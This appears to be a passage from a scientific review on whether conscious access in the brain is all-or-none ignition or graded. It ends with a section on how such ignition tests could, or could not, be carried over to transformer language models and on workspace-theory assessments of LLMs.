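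Noise sometimes triggered ignition in the model without any stimulus, at a different moment on each trial. Averaged over many trials, these abrupt events formed a smooth ramp, the same shape as the prefrontal activity before the monkeys' false alarms. Like the earlier simulations, the model shows that ignition can account for the recordings, but it doesn't rule out a graded frontal response with a cut-off for reporting.

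The recordings also leave open where the decisive step happens. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* combines recordings from mice with a small network model. It reports that the prefrontal cortex was necessary for the late, report-related activity in V1, but acted only through the parietal cortex, which could still block that activity.

### What happens when a visible stimulus disappears

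The largest test of workspace theory so far used stimuli well above the threshold. The Cogitate consortium organised it as an adversarial collaboration, in which defenders of rival theories agreed in advance on the experiment and on the results that would count against them, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The rival was integrated information theory, whose supporters identify consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself and locate it mainly at the back of the cortex. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 256 participants: 120 had brain scans, 102 had magnetic recordings of their brain activity, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

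Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and watched for rare targets. Workspace theorists predicted a short burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared, followed by a return to baseline while the brain kept the content in a silent form. When the picture disappeared, the blank screen would become the new content, and the prefrontal cortex would ignite again. The theorists also predicted that prefrontal activity would carry information about what people saw and would synchronise briefly with areas specialised for faces or objects.

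Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 99 responded to pictures in general and 24 to particular categories, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found that pattern at 10 electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. An exploratory analysis also found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but after only 0.15 seconds.

Prefrontal activity carried some of the expected information. A classifier could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using the prefrontal electrodes, compared with over 95% using electrodes at the back of the cortex. In prefrontal cortex, neither the implanted electrodes nor the scanner showed which way a face was turned. Magnetic recordings showed this with 35% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance, and even that signal may have come from other areas. The implanted electrodes also did not show in prefrontal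 cortex which particular face or object a person was seeing. The preregistered measure of synchrony supported neither theory, although an exploratory measure found brief prefrontal links of the kind workspace theorists expected. Integrated information theory's central prediction was also unsupported, because the sustained synchrony it required at the back of the cortex was missing.

Dehaene replied in the paper's supplementary information that participants may never have consciously attended to the disappearance, which was always irrelevant to their task. He suggested making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having the object move behind a screen. He also argued that prefrontal neurons with different preferences are intermingled, so large electrodes blur their signals. In his view, the positive findings matter more than the null ones.

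Intermingled neurons could explain why the electrodes didn't reveal a face's identity. They are a less convincing explanation for the missing second burst, because electrodes can detect a general rise in activity without separating one content from another, and they did detect such a rise at onset. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an outside commentary, also concludes that insensitive measurement can't explain the missing burst. Inattention remains a possible explanation, but workspace theorists had accepted the prediction for this task before they saw the data. Ferrante and colleagues add that the participants' experience clearly changed when the screen went blank, and that workspace theory doesn't explain this change.

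Dehaene also points out that brain recordings show only correlations, and he is waiting for experiments that intervene in animal brains. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* now sets out tests in monkeys and mice.

A later reply from the theory's defenders, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, counts the brief response after onset as a confirmation of ignition, because it occurred however long the picture was shown and whether or not the picture was relevant to the task. The reply also argues that an experiment with only clearly visible pictures could not test the theory's most central predictions, which are about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

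That objection is fair for the all-or-none claim, and Dehaene (2026) still treats ignition as a key prediction of the theory in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*. But the objection also weakens the confirmation, because the consortium registered no prediction about how responses near the threshold are distributed, and its pictures were never near the threshold. Even a prefrontal burst at both onset and disappearance would have been compatible with a response that grows gradually with visibility.

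## Single-trial brain responses as two states or one continuum

Average responses fit both ignition and a graded response, so experimenters have to look at individual trials. They can present the same stimulus many times at a strength that people notice about half the time. If content enters the workspace completely or not at all, the late responses should fall into two groups, one near the level recorded without a stimulus and one much higher. If entry is graded, the responses should scatter around a single intermediate value.

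Two groups also affect the spread of the responses. Suppose that a share β of the trials belongs to the high group, that the means of the two groups are a distance D apart, and that responses within each group have a standard deviation σ. The variance across all trials is then

σ² + β(1 − β)D²

The second term is largest at β = 0.5 and vanishes at β = 0 and β = 1. The spread should therefore peak near the threshold and shrink for stimuli that people always or never notice. This peak is easier to detect than two separate groups. Two bell curves of equal size and width produce two visible humps only if D exceeds 2σ, but at D = 2σ the combined standard deviation is already 41% above σ.

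### Visibility ratings during the attentional blink

Early evidence for two groups came from what people said they saw. In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) used the attentional blink and asked participants to rate the visibility of target words on a continuous scale. Participants used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it, or did not detect it at all.

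In a masking condition in the same paper, people gave masked words medium ratings, which is evidence against the idea that they simply avoid the middle of a scale. It also shows that ratings of words near the threshold do not always fall into two groups. Masking alone doesn't explain the difference, since masked digits in a later study by Del Cul and colleagues produced ratings that clustered at the two ends.

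The result for the blink has not been replicated consistently either. According to *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence*, Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, observed medium visibility for characters shown during the blink and could not replicate the earlier finding that medium visibility was absent for words.

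In scalp recordings from 2005, which Dehaene (2026) presents in a lecture, early visual responses to seen and missed words were identical at 96 and 180 milliseconds, then diverged suddenly at around 270. He describes the difference in the late positive waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds, as all-or-none. These are again averages of trials sorted by whether people reported seeing the word, so a graded response with a cut-off for reporting could also produce them.

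In another experiment on the blink, participants watched a rapid series of coloured circles that contained two squares, then reported the colours of the squares. The experimenters modelled the errors for the second square as a mixture of random guesses and memories that cluster around the true colour. The interval between the squares changed the share of guesses but not the width of the cluster, so the experimenters concluded that awareness is all-or-none. *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* argues that the estimated width was already close to the highest value such fits produce, so a weaker signal could only appear as more guessing. A mixture model can therefore fit well even if the signal merely gets weaker.

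### A faint vowel at six levels

*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) applies the prediction to single-trial brain recordings. Twenty participants listened for a 200-millisecond French vowel, "a" or "e", in continuous noise. The vowel was 13, 11, 9, 7 or 5 decibels below the noise, and a sixth condition contained only noise. Each participant completed 160 trials per level while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. After each trial, they said which vowel they had heard, guessing if necessary, and rated its audibility on an 11-point scale.

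Near the threshold, at −9 and −7 decibels, the ratings formed one cluster around zero and another above the middle of the scale. In every participant, the ratings varied most near the threshold. The instructions may have contributed to this pattern. They told participants to use the left half of the scale if they doubted that there was a vowel and the right half if they were certain, which encourages a yes-or-no decision before the rating.

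To reduce each brain response to one number, the researchers trained a separate decoder at each moment of the trial to distinguish the loudest vowel from noise alone. They then applied the decoders to trials at all loudness levels, always testing on blocks not used for training. The number was each trial's distance from the boundary between the two classes rather than a probability, so it avoids the logistic function's distortion.

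From about 150 milliseconds after the vowel began, the average readout rose nonlinearly with the sound level, which fits both accounts. The spread across trials was more informative. It stayed flat or rose slightly with the sound level until about 200 milliseconds, and after that it was largest at sound levels near the threshold.

### Models of a single trial

Sergent and colleagues then compared models of the readout x at sound level s. Below, N(x; m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

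In the null model, the sound has no effect on the readout:

p(x | s) = N(x; μ, σ²)

In the graded model, each sound level produces a single bell curve, whose centre rises along an S-shaped curve:

p(x | s) = N(x; μ(s), σ(s)²)

μ(s) = c + L / (1 + e^(−k(s − θ)))

σ(s) = aμ(s) + b

The last line lets the spread change in proportion to the mean. The researchers also described a linear version, in which the mean follows a straight line but never falls below its value for noise alone:

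μ(s) = μ_max + m(s − s_max)

Here s_max is the loudest level, μ_max is the mean response to it, and m is the slope. They treated this version as a special case of the S-shaped model and left it out of the formal comparison.

In the two-state model, which they call the bifurcation model, each trial belongs to either a high or a low state:

p(x | s) = β(s) N(x; μ_high(s), σ²) + (1 − β(s)) N(x; μ_noise, σ²)

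β(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − θ)))

μ_high(s) = h + H / (1 + e^(−q(s − θ)))

In the model, a louder vowel makes the high state more likely and can also raise the response within that state, so the response to heard vowels can vary by degree. The mean response in the low state is always the same as for noise alone, so at this stage of processing a missed vowel should produce, on average, no more response than no vowel at all.

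For each participant and each 30-millisecond window, the researchers fitted the models to four fifths of the trials and scored their predictions on the rest. The two-state model has seven parameters and the graded model six, but extra parameters don't automatically improve predictions of new trials. The researchers also estimated how likely each model was to be the most common one in the population. The graded model led for the first 250 milliseconds. From 250 to 700 milliseconds, the probability for the two-state model stayed above 95% most of the time, and afterwards the graded model seemed to lead again. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) re-analysed the data and found that the models led in the same order.

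### How much the comparison excludes

The two-state model beat one particular graded model, in which the spread is tied to the mean and so can only rise or fall steadily as the sound gets louder. In some other graded systems, the spread peaks at intermediate volumes.

For example, suppose that in the earlier logistic curve, which has its midpoint at 50, the effective dose varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of the response is then about 0.21 at a dose of 50, but only about 0.01 at 40 and 60. The distribution of responses at 50 still has a single peak, yet a two-state model could fit such data better than a graded model whose spread can't peak at intermediate doses. Such fluctuations are plausible because the state of the monkeys' brains before the stimulus weakly predicted detection in the experiment by van Vugt and colleagues.

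Sergent and colleagues also compared responses to vowels that participants rated as heard (at least 30% audible) and not heard. In the two-state model, only the response to heard vowels grows with the sound level. According to the researchers, a graded model predicts growth in both groups and no interaction between sound level and report. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, they found an interaction (p = 0.011).

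This result is weaker than it looks, because a graded signal can also produce an interaction. Suppose the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a person reports hearing the vowel whenever it exceeds 1. If the mean signal rises from 1 to 3, the average signal rises by about 1.3 on heard trials and by only 0.4 on unheard trials. An interaction doesn't establish the more specific prediction that the response to unheard vowels stays at the level for noise alone.

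The fitted two-state model could also predict from a brain response whether the participant would report hearing the vowel. Between 250 and 700 milliseconds, it scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers fitted the model without using any reports, which is useful for patients who cannot communicate. But the score does not favour two states over a continuum. Both states have the same standard deviation, so the odds of the high state rise steadily with the readout. At any one sound level, sorting trials by these odds therefore gives the same order as sorting them by the readout, which would also predict reports if responses were graded.

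### Listening without a task

Reporting means choosing between two options, so preparing a report could split the brain responses into two groups. To check this, Sergent and colleagues played the same sounds to the same participants on another day, without any task related to the sounds. Between sounds, participants clicked when a green circle appeared, answered quiz questions or said what was on their mind. Half of the participants did this session first.

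The P3 wave disappeared, but other late activity lasted until about 700 milliseconds. Its spread across trials again peaked at intermediate sound levels, now at −7 to −5 decibels. The researchers expected this shift, because people who aren't attending to a sound need it to be louder to hear it. When asked what was on their mind, participants answered "the sound" 19% of the time, and the two-state model predicted these answers from the preceding brain activity. Seven participants who had never done the vowel task showed the same pattern of activity.

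This is the best evidence that the late split does not depend on reporting. It is less complete than the evidence from the session with reports, because the main article formally compares the models only for the session with reports. The researchers also matched the spread of brain activity to each person's audibility ratings from that session. They shifted the ratings by one or two levels, and choosing whichever shift gave the closer match makes a correlation easier to find.

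The missing P3 counts against part of workspace theory. Sergent and colleagues conclude that the P3 reflects decisions about what people perceive rather than access itself. They propose that access without a task involves a "global playground", a set of brain areas that share a content without using it for a particular purpose. A task adds decision processes, which turn the playground into a workspace.

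It is uncertain whether the playground is global. The estimated sources included temporal and inferior frontal cortex, but the researchers say the frontal activity might be an artefact of activity in the temporal lobes. If so, a loop within auditory cortex could produce two groups of responses without broadcasting anything, as the single self-exciting unit did in the earlier simulation.

### Awareness that comes in degrees

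Some theorists expect awareness to be a continuum. Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, contrasted Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion with the view that conscious perception varies in clarity and has a vague fringe. Researchers who favour this view often use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four steps from no experience through a "brief glimpse" to a clear experience.

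In *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, Kumar and Srinivasan (2026) showed participants a scene for 100 milliseconds at one of eight contrasts, with a ring of letters on top of it. Participants had to find an X or an N among the letters, say whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and rate how clearly they had seen it. The letter task was easy when the other letters were all O's and harder when they were all different.

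Kumar and Srinivasan fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's average ratings and analysed the 25 people whose data it fitted well. The ratings rose more gradually when the letter task was hard (high load). At the average estimated steepness, the middle 80% of the rise took about 13 percentage points of contrast under high load and 8 under low load. Accuracy rose equally steeply in both conditions. They conclude that awareness is graded and becomes more graded when attention is scarce.

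The slope of an average rating curve can't distinguish the two-state account from the continuous one, because two-state responses also produce a shallower average curve if distraction makes the threshold vary more from trial to trial.

Brain recordings can also look graded. *Neural electrophysiological correlates of detection and identification awareness* describes an experiment by Tagliabue and colleagues in which people judged light and dark gratings and rated their awareness. The visual awareness negativity, a wave researchers associate with seeing, and a later positive wave both grew gradually with the ratings. These amplitudes are averages for each rating, so they have the same weakness.

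Workspace theorists can accept that people see some stimuli more clearly than others. In Dehaene's current model, the amplitude of the late stages increases with visibility. Allowing for these degrees makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. It still differs from a graded account in that few trials should fall between the baseline and the weakest ignited response. In the two-state model, the constant h helps set the size of this gap. If the high state starts close to the baseline, the two accounts are difficult to tell apart.

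Another difficulty is that ratings may reflect the quality of the content rather than the degree of awareness. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods can't distinguish all-or-none awareness of graded contents from graded awareness. Someone who reports a brief glimpse may have been dimly aware of the picture or fully aware of a poor impression of it.

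### Colours, meanings and parts of a word

The levels-of-processing hypothesis tries to reconcile the conflicting results by holding that awareness is graded for simple features such as colour but all-or-none for meaning. *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon* (Windey and Cleeremans, 2015) also treats awareness as both. In the experiment behind the hypothesis, summarised in *Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing*, participants judged either the colour or the numerical size of coloured numbers. Their accuracy and awareness ratings both rose more gradually when they judged colour. The hypothesis could explain why words and digits have produced two groups of ratings, because tasks with these stimuli usually involve meaning. It doesn't explain why masked words produced medium ratings in 2004.

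Sergent and colleagues have some evidence against a strict version of it. They chose a steady vowel sound because complex or abruptly changing sounds might themselves produce nonlinear responses. Vowels still belong to language categories, so they repeated the experiment with pure tones in five people and again found the two-state pattern, with and without a task. But five people is a small sample, and telling a high tone from a low one is still a choice between two categories.

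Workspace theorists can account for intermediate reports with the partial awareness hypothesis. As Kumar and Srinivasan describe it, the colour, shape and meaning of a stimulus can enter awareness separately, so someone may see that a word is red without seeing which word it is. On this view, awareness of each part is all-or-none, even though awareness of the whole word seems graded.

The attentional blink provides some support for this idea. Zivony, Shanny and Lamy (2018), in *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink*, asked people to report either the colour of the second target or its identity or category. The blink impaired reports of identity and category more than reports of colour, although people reported all three about equally well outside the blink. If the whole target either entered awareness or did not, all of its features should have suffered equally.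 Zivony and colleagues instead conclude that the blink disrupts perception itself and leaves a poorer representation of complex features, which could be a matter of degree.

Partial awareness can explain almost any intermediate rating of a whole stimulus, because a few all-or-none parts can add up to many levels. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure each part separately and check whether the measurements for each part fall into two groups.

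### One continuum and a cut-off

Signal detection theory can also explain all-or-none ratings, if people use a series of cut-offs to convert the continuous internal signal into a rating. If the cut-offs are close together, medium ratings will be rare. Suppose the signal at threshold is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person who gives medium ratings only to signals between −0.1 and 0.1 will use them on 8% of trials and give extreme ratings on the other 92%, half at each end. If the medium range extends from −1 to 1, the same signal distribution will produce medium ratings on 68% of trials.

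*Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* reports that a model with only continuous internal variables describes visibility ratings adequately. Explaining those ratings therefore doesn't require a second state, although the result doesn't exclude one. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* applies a signal detection model and finds that the blink makes people less sensitive to the second target but no more reluctant to report it. Lower sensitivity could mean that the signal is weaker on every trial, or that ignition fails more often.

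Sergent and colleagues reply that standard detection models place the split at the decision stage, whereas they found it when people had nothing to decide. This counts against the idea that rating cut-offs create the two groups, since no one rated the sounds in the passive session. It doesn't answer the objection that a graded signal whose effective dose fluctuates can produce the same peak in variability.

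Dehaene brings the two theories closer together by suggesting that ignition may be the all-or-none conclusion of a process in which the brain weighs incoming evidence against its expectations. In one experiment, his collaborators changed these expectations by making most trials visible in some blocks and invisible in others. Expectations, evidence and reported visibility influenced brain activity in sequence, and reported visibility dominated the last, sustained stage. On Dehaene's view, the evidence can be continuous, as in signal detection theory, even though the conclusion is categorical. The remaining disagreement is whether the brain reaches that conclusion spontaneously or only when someone needs to decide.

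### Contents that reach only some processes

Dennett's idea of fame involves a different kind of degree, which is the number of processes a content reaches, regardless of signal strength. Schwitzgebel mentions that people adjust their posture in response to many sources of information that they can't fully report. People also seem to integrate information they can only partly report in skilled activities such as sport and handling tools.

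Schwitzgebel lists several replies that defenders of ignition could make. They can accept that specialised processes exchange some information outside the workspace, which would explain the adjustments of posture. They can also say that some experiences are too brief or subtle for people to report with confidence. Both replies are reasonable, but defenders would need an independent way to recognise such cases. Otherwise they could explain away any evidence of partial availability.

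Single-trial distributions could help if researchers measured how many processes a content reaches. Suppose ten processes can each use a content. If the content reaches each one independently with probability one half, it will reach between three and seven of them on 89% of trials. If entry is all-or-none, it will never reach an intermediate number. Sergent and colleagues' decoder can't show how many processes a content reached, because it reduces activity across the whole scalp to evidence that a sound was present. A strong response could mean that many processes had the content, or that a few had a strong version of it.

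### What the human evidence supports

The evidence for two states is strongest for late responses to faint sounds. From about 250 to 700 milliseconds after the sound, a mixture of two states describes these responses better than a single bell curve whose spread varies with its mean, and the peak in variability remains when listeners don't have to report what they heard. Ratings provide less consistent evidence because their distribution depends on the stimulus, the task and how people use the scale.

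The sound level varied at random between trials, so the experiment couldn't test for hysteresis and doesn't show whether the brain has two stable states. The late split could also come from a steep but graded response to a fluctuating signal. Researchers could test this by comparing trials with the same sound level and a similar early brain response. If fluctuations in the early signal cause the split, it should shrink among these trials, whereas a split that arises later should remain. However, early responses on single trials are noisy, so some of the split might remain in either case.

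## What transformers lack that the brain tests rely on

The experiment with faint vowels relied on several facts about brains. The same sound produces a different response on every trial, the response unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, and neurons excite one another in loops that might hold activity in either of two states. A single pass through a transformer has no random noise, no loop and no comparable time course. An experimenter can still set a dose, take a readout and compare one-state and two-state models, but the result may not mean what it would in a brain.

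### The same input gives the same activations

A released language model's trained parameters usually no longer change, so the same text produces the same activations in every layer. If an experimenter runs the model a thousand times on a text exactly at the threshold, the readout takes the same value each time, and its distribution has one peak whether or not anything like ignition occurs. Chance enters only at the end of the pass, when the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. Rounding can add tiny differences between runs, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order.

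The experimenter has to vary the stimuli to get a distribution. Van Rooyen adapts the vowel test to language models this way, using the number of clues that a text gives about an unnamed concept as the dose and the output of a linear decoder at one layer as the readout. Concepts take the place of participants, so the result generalises to new concepts of the same kind, not to new people. Several retrained copies of a model could supply a population, but a researcher studying one released model doesn't have them.

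Two peaks can then also arise because some concepts are easier than others. Suppose each concept has a graded response that follows the earlier logistic curve with a steepness of 0.5, but the midpoint is 44 for half the concepts and 56 for the other half. At a dose of 50, half the readouts are 0.95 and half are 0.05. The two peaks correspond to the easier and harder concepts, and the model has no second state.

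How an experimenter weakens a stimulus can also create the two groups of responses. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) weakens texts by masking words at random, swapping words for others of the same type, or adding random noise to the vectors that represent them. If one word decides the answer, masking half of the words removes it from about half of the texts, and the responses fall into two groups because the stimuli do. Random noise varies continuously, but the experimenter has to choose its size, whereas in a brain the size of the noise is a property of the brain. That size determines whether the earlier logistic curve produces one peak or two.

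Some of the brain's variation comes from activity already under way when the stimulus arrives. Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of such self-driven activity in transformers a key difference from the brain. They add that without it, transformers cannot reproduce signatures of consciousness found in the resting brain, which sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt. The closest equivalent in a language model is the preceding text, which the experimenter controls as part of the input.

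Determinism also has an advantage. Neuroscientists compare distributions because they can't repeat a trial with everything unchanged except the dose. With a language model they can, and they can trace the response to a single text at as many doses as they like. Clues come in whole numbers, but other doses can vary continuously. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's report on the J-space, blend the input vectors of two country names, e_A and e_B:

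(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

Here α can take any value from 0 to 1.

### How steep a stack of layers can be

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same sub-networks, and each layer consists of continuous operations. The whole pass is therefore continuous, so a small enough change in α produces an arbitrarily small change in the readout, with no true jump. This guarantee fails in mixture-of-experts models, where the choice of experts can change abruptly. A dense pass also has no hysteresis, because it starts afresh every time and produces one set of activations for each input. If an experimenter raises α over a series of separate runs and then lowers it again, the readout follows the same curve in both directions.

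That curve can be extremely steep. If each layer multiplies a small difference between two inputs by 1.5, then 20 layers multiply it by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The self-exciting unit from the simulations reaches a slope of 3,300 only at w = 3.9997, and it becomes bistable above w = 4.

If the readout can change by at most 1, its rise takes up only about 0.0003 of a dose scale from 0 to 1. A sweep in steps of 0.01 would probably miss all the values between the floor and the ceiling. But the experimenter can repeatedly halve the interval that contains the rise, and 15 halvings shrink an interval of 1 to 0.00003, a tenth of the width of the rise. This requires precise arithmetic, because many models run on numbers rounded to two or three significant digits, which can turn a continuous rise into visible steps.

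A stack of layers can even imitate the bistable unit. In steps of one time unit, the equation for that unit with w = 8, θ = 5.5 and I = 1.5 becomes

x_next = x + F(x), with F(x) = −x + σ(8x − 4)

This has the same form as a residual stream update. If each layer performs one step and the input sets the starting value, the values for three nearly identical inputs change as follows.

| Input | After 3 layers | After 6 layers | After 10 layers |
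|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5001 | 0.5008 | 0.506 | 0.60 |
| 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The inputs 0.49 and 0.51 separate late and end up near opposite extremes, much as trials do in the simulated brain. The middle row shows that the response is still continuous. More layers would narrow the range of inputs that end up in between, but would not eliminate it.

Trained models may contain amplification of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately, responds to different directions. In the middle layers, it responded about ten times as strongly to J-space directions as to random ones. This figure can't replace the 1.5 in the calculation above, because it compares J-space directions with random ones and doesn't show whether the block's output adds to the same content or to something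 else.

### Three stand-ins for time

Recurrent activity in the brain both refines the current content and carries it forward. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these tasks fall on two axes in a transformer. Successive layers refine the vector at one position in the text, and attention brings in information from earlier positions. Depth-recurrent models add a third axis by passing their vectors through the same block of layers several times before producing a token.

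| Stand-in for time | One step | How later stages influence earlier ones | Two stable states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | The next layer, with its own parameters | They can't within a pass | Not in a dense model |
| Generated tokens | A new pass over the longer text | Through the chosen token | Possible |
| Iterations | The same block of layers again | Through the whole vector | Possible |

Rahbar uses layers as a proxy for processing time and calls this "principled but imperfect". One problem is that a readout may rise suddenly with depth but gradually with dose. For example, a readout might be zero up to layer 19 and equal to the dose from layer 20 onwards. It would jump between those two layers, but from layer 20 onwards it would increase linearly with dose. Del Cul and colleagues measured responses against dose, so a curve fitted across layers measures something different.

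Generated tokens give a transformer feedback, but they carry little information. Attention lets later positions use what the model computed at earlier ones, but only in higher layers, so a result from layer 60 can influence layer 61 and above at later positions. It can reach layer 1 only by affecting which token comes next. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream at each position consists of thousands of numbers.

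This loop could still have two long-lasting states. Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question repeatedly in one conversation and gives the same answer as last time 95% of the time. Its runs of "yes" would then average 20 answers. Its behaviour depends on its history, as in a bistable system, but that history is in the text, so an experimenter could move the model to the other state by typing a different answer into the conversation. The same full text would still produce the same activations on separate passes.

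Persistence is an even poorer sign of ignition in a transformer than in the brain. Stored vectors don't fade, and attention can retrieve them at any later position. Gurnee and colleagues observe that the model's workspace therefore doesn't need to keep a content active. This makes a vector's continued availability weak evidence that its content ever entered the workspace. Experimenters would have to measure whether later processing uses that content.

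The iterations of a depth-recurrent model come closest to the brain's loops, because the whole vector returns to the same block. Rahbar examined one such model, Huginn, and reported a sharper transition across iterations than across layers. A loop doesn't guarantee two stable states, as the self-exciting unit with w = 3 showed. An experimenter can test for them directly by keeping the text the same, starting the loop from different internal vectors and checking whether it settles into different states.

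### Ordinary operations that resemble a switch

Transformers use a function called softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. Attention uses it to decide how much weight each earlier token gets, and the last stage of the model uses it to compute the probabilities of the next token. With scores z_1, z_2 and so on, the share of option i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

With two options, softmax gives each a share equal to the logistic function of the difference between its score and the other's. Suppose one country's score rises in a straight line from 0 to 10 as α goes from 0 to 1, while the other's falls from 10 to 0. The first country's share is 0.12 at α = 0.4, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.88 at 0.6. Both scores change steadily and neither suppresses the other, but the shares change sharply around α = 0.5. They also appear to compete for a limited capacity, because one can grow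 only if others shrink. Reading the scores before softmax avoids this problem, as it did for the simple probe.

Normalisation causes a different distortion. Before most computations, a transformer rescales each vector to a standard length so that its numbers don't grow or shrink too much. Suppose a content contributes a component of size s, and all other components, at right angles to it, have a combined length b. After rescaling, the content's share of the length is

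s / √(s² + b²)

If b is 0.01, this share is 0.10 at s = 0.001, 0.71 at s = 0.01 and 0.995 at s = 0.1. On a dose scale from 0 to 1, the content seems to switch on near the bottom and then stay at a constant strength, even though the original component grows in proportion to the dose throughout.

The most important confound is that a model must output a single token at each step, even if its evidence is evenly split. Suppose the probability p of answering "yes" rises gradually with the dose. Each sampled answer is still either "yes" or "no", and the answers vary most when p is 0.5. Sampling thus reproduces both the two groups and the peak in variability near the threshold, even if the model doesn't have two distinct internal states. The activations at later positions may also split into two groups, because the sampled token is now part of the text. Always choosing the most probable token removes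 the randomness, but the answer then changes abruptly when p crosses 0.5.

The model also prepares its output before a token is sampled. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space content suddenly becomes much better at predicting the next token in the final few layers. They call these "motor" layers and place the end of the workspace just before them. A sharp change in the motor layers may reflect the choice of a word rather than access to content. The prefrontal recordings from monkeys have the same ambiguity, because the animals had to choose where to look.

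Experimenters can reduce this confound by reading earlier layers at positions where the next word does not depend on the content of interest. In one prompt, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to count to five and introspect deeply. Claude wrote only numbers, but words related to introspection appeared in the J-space at intermediate layers. In the last few layers, the readout changed to the predicted next token. But earlier J-space readouts are not fully independent of output, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the tokens the model may produce.

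### Judging a workspace from the architecture

Some researchers have assessed language models without measuring a response curve. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises a report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors that identifies indicators associated with leading theories of consciousness and shows how to check AI systems for them. Butlin, Long and others published an updated account in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026.

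In July 2026, Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Long applied a modified version of the workspace indicators to the J-space findings. Their commentary, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists four conditions:

- specialised modules work in parallel;
- a workspace of limited capacity creates a bottleneck between them;
- the workspace sends its content to all modules;
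- what enters next depends on the current state of the workspace.

None of these conditions requires entry to be sudden or all-or-none. A system in which contents gained influence gradually could satisfy all four.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues also distinguish three possible findings. A model might have a set of accessible representations, a unified stream of them, or a workspace with the full structure the theory describes. They find the evidence for an accessible set strong but want more evidence for a workspace-like structure. Limited capacity and competition for entry would help show that the representations form a single stream, since without these a separate mechanism could be making each one accessible. They are not especially concerned about whether language models meet every architectural requirement, because some requirements may be specific to humans.

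Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) instead rate models on six markers in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*. They posted this preprint in January, before the J-space report, and inferred most of their ratings from the general design of transformers.

| Marker | Rating for base transformers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global availability | Partial | Layers read from and write to a shared residual stream |
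| Several producers and consumers | Partial | Attention heads and other components work in parallel |
| Coordinated selection | Partial | Attention favours some contents, but no coordinator suppresses the rest |
| Limited capacity | Weak | The design sets no explicit limit on what becomes available |
| Persistence with controlled update | Absent | Nothing carries over beyond the current episode |
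| Selection guided by goals | Absent | The model has no explicit goal state apart from the prompt |

Tait, Rode and Bensemann had low confidence in the three partial ratings and mostly high confidence in the others. They raised their persistence ratings to partial for deployed versions of GPT and Claude, which can store information between conversations. Five agent systems with a built-in workspace scored higher still, but they warn against generalising from systems designed to fit the theory.

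The ratings for capacity and persistence show the limits of this approach. Gurnee and colleagues later estimated that only about 25 J-space directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, although nothing in the transformer design sets such a limit. Training can therefore create a limit that a description of the architecture doesn't reveal. The persistence rating depends on memory beyond the current episode, whereas brain tests of ignition require activity that lasts a fraction of a second. A model without such memory could still have a functional equivalent of that brief activity.

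Van Rooyen's method for measuring error rates also does not apply to such assessments, because it requires a distribution of readouts. He also cites a broader problem from Browning and Veit. Researchers who apply a human indicator to an animal can appeal to similarities in structure, function and evolution, though they are less confident for more distant species. None of these similarities supports applying a human indicator to a machine.

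### Whether depth and tokens can replace loops

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lack of loops may matter less than it seems. A network without loops can reproduce any recurrent computation for as many steps as it has layers. It is also more flexible, because each layer can have its own parameters, while a recurrent network has to use the same ones at every step. For longer computations, a language model can write intermediate results as tokens and read them again, in principle without limit, although putting each result into words restricts how much information it can carry.

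Dehaene and Naccache accept much of this argument. They suggest that a transformer's depth could mimic the temporal dynamics of the human workspace, and they cite work that treats successive transformer layers as equivalent to a recurrent network. They also count token-by-token generation as a dynamic loop that links current J-space content to past and future output. When the model just continues its own output, the resulting text reminds them of mind wandering, and the text breaks down when researchers remove the J-space content.

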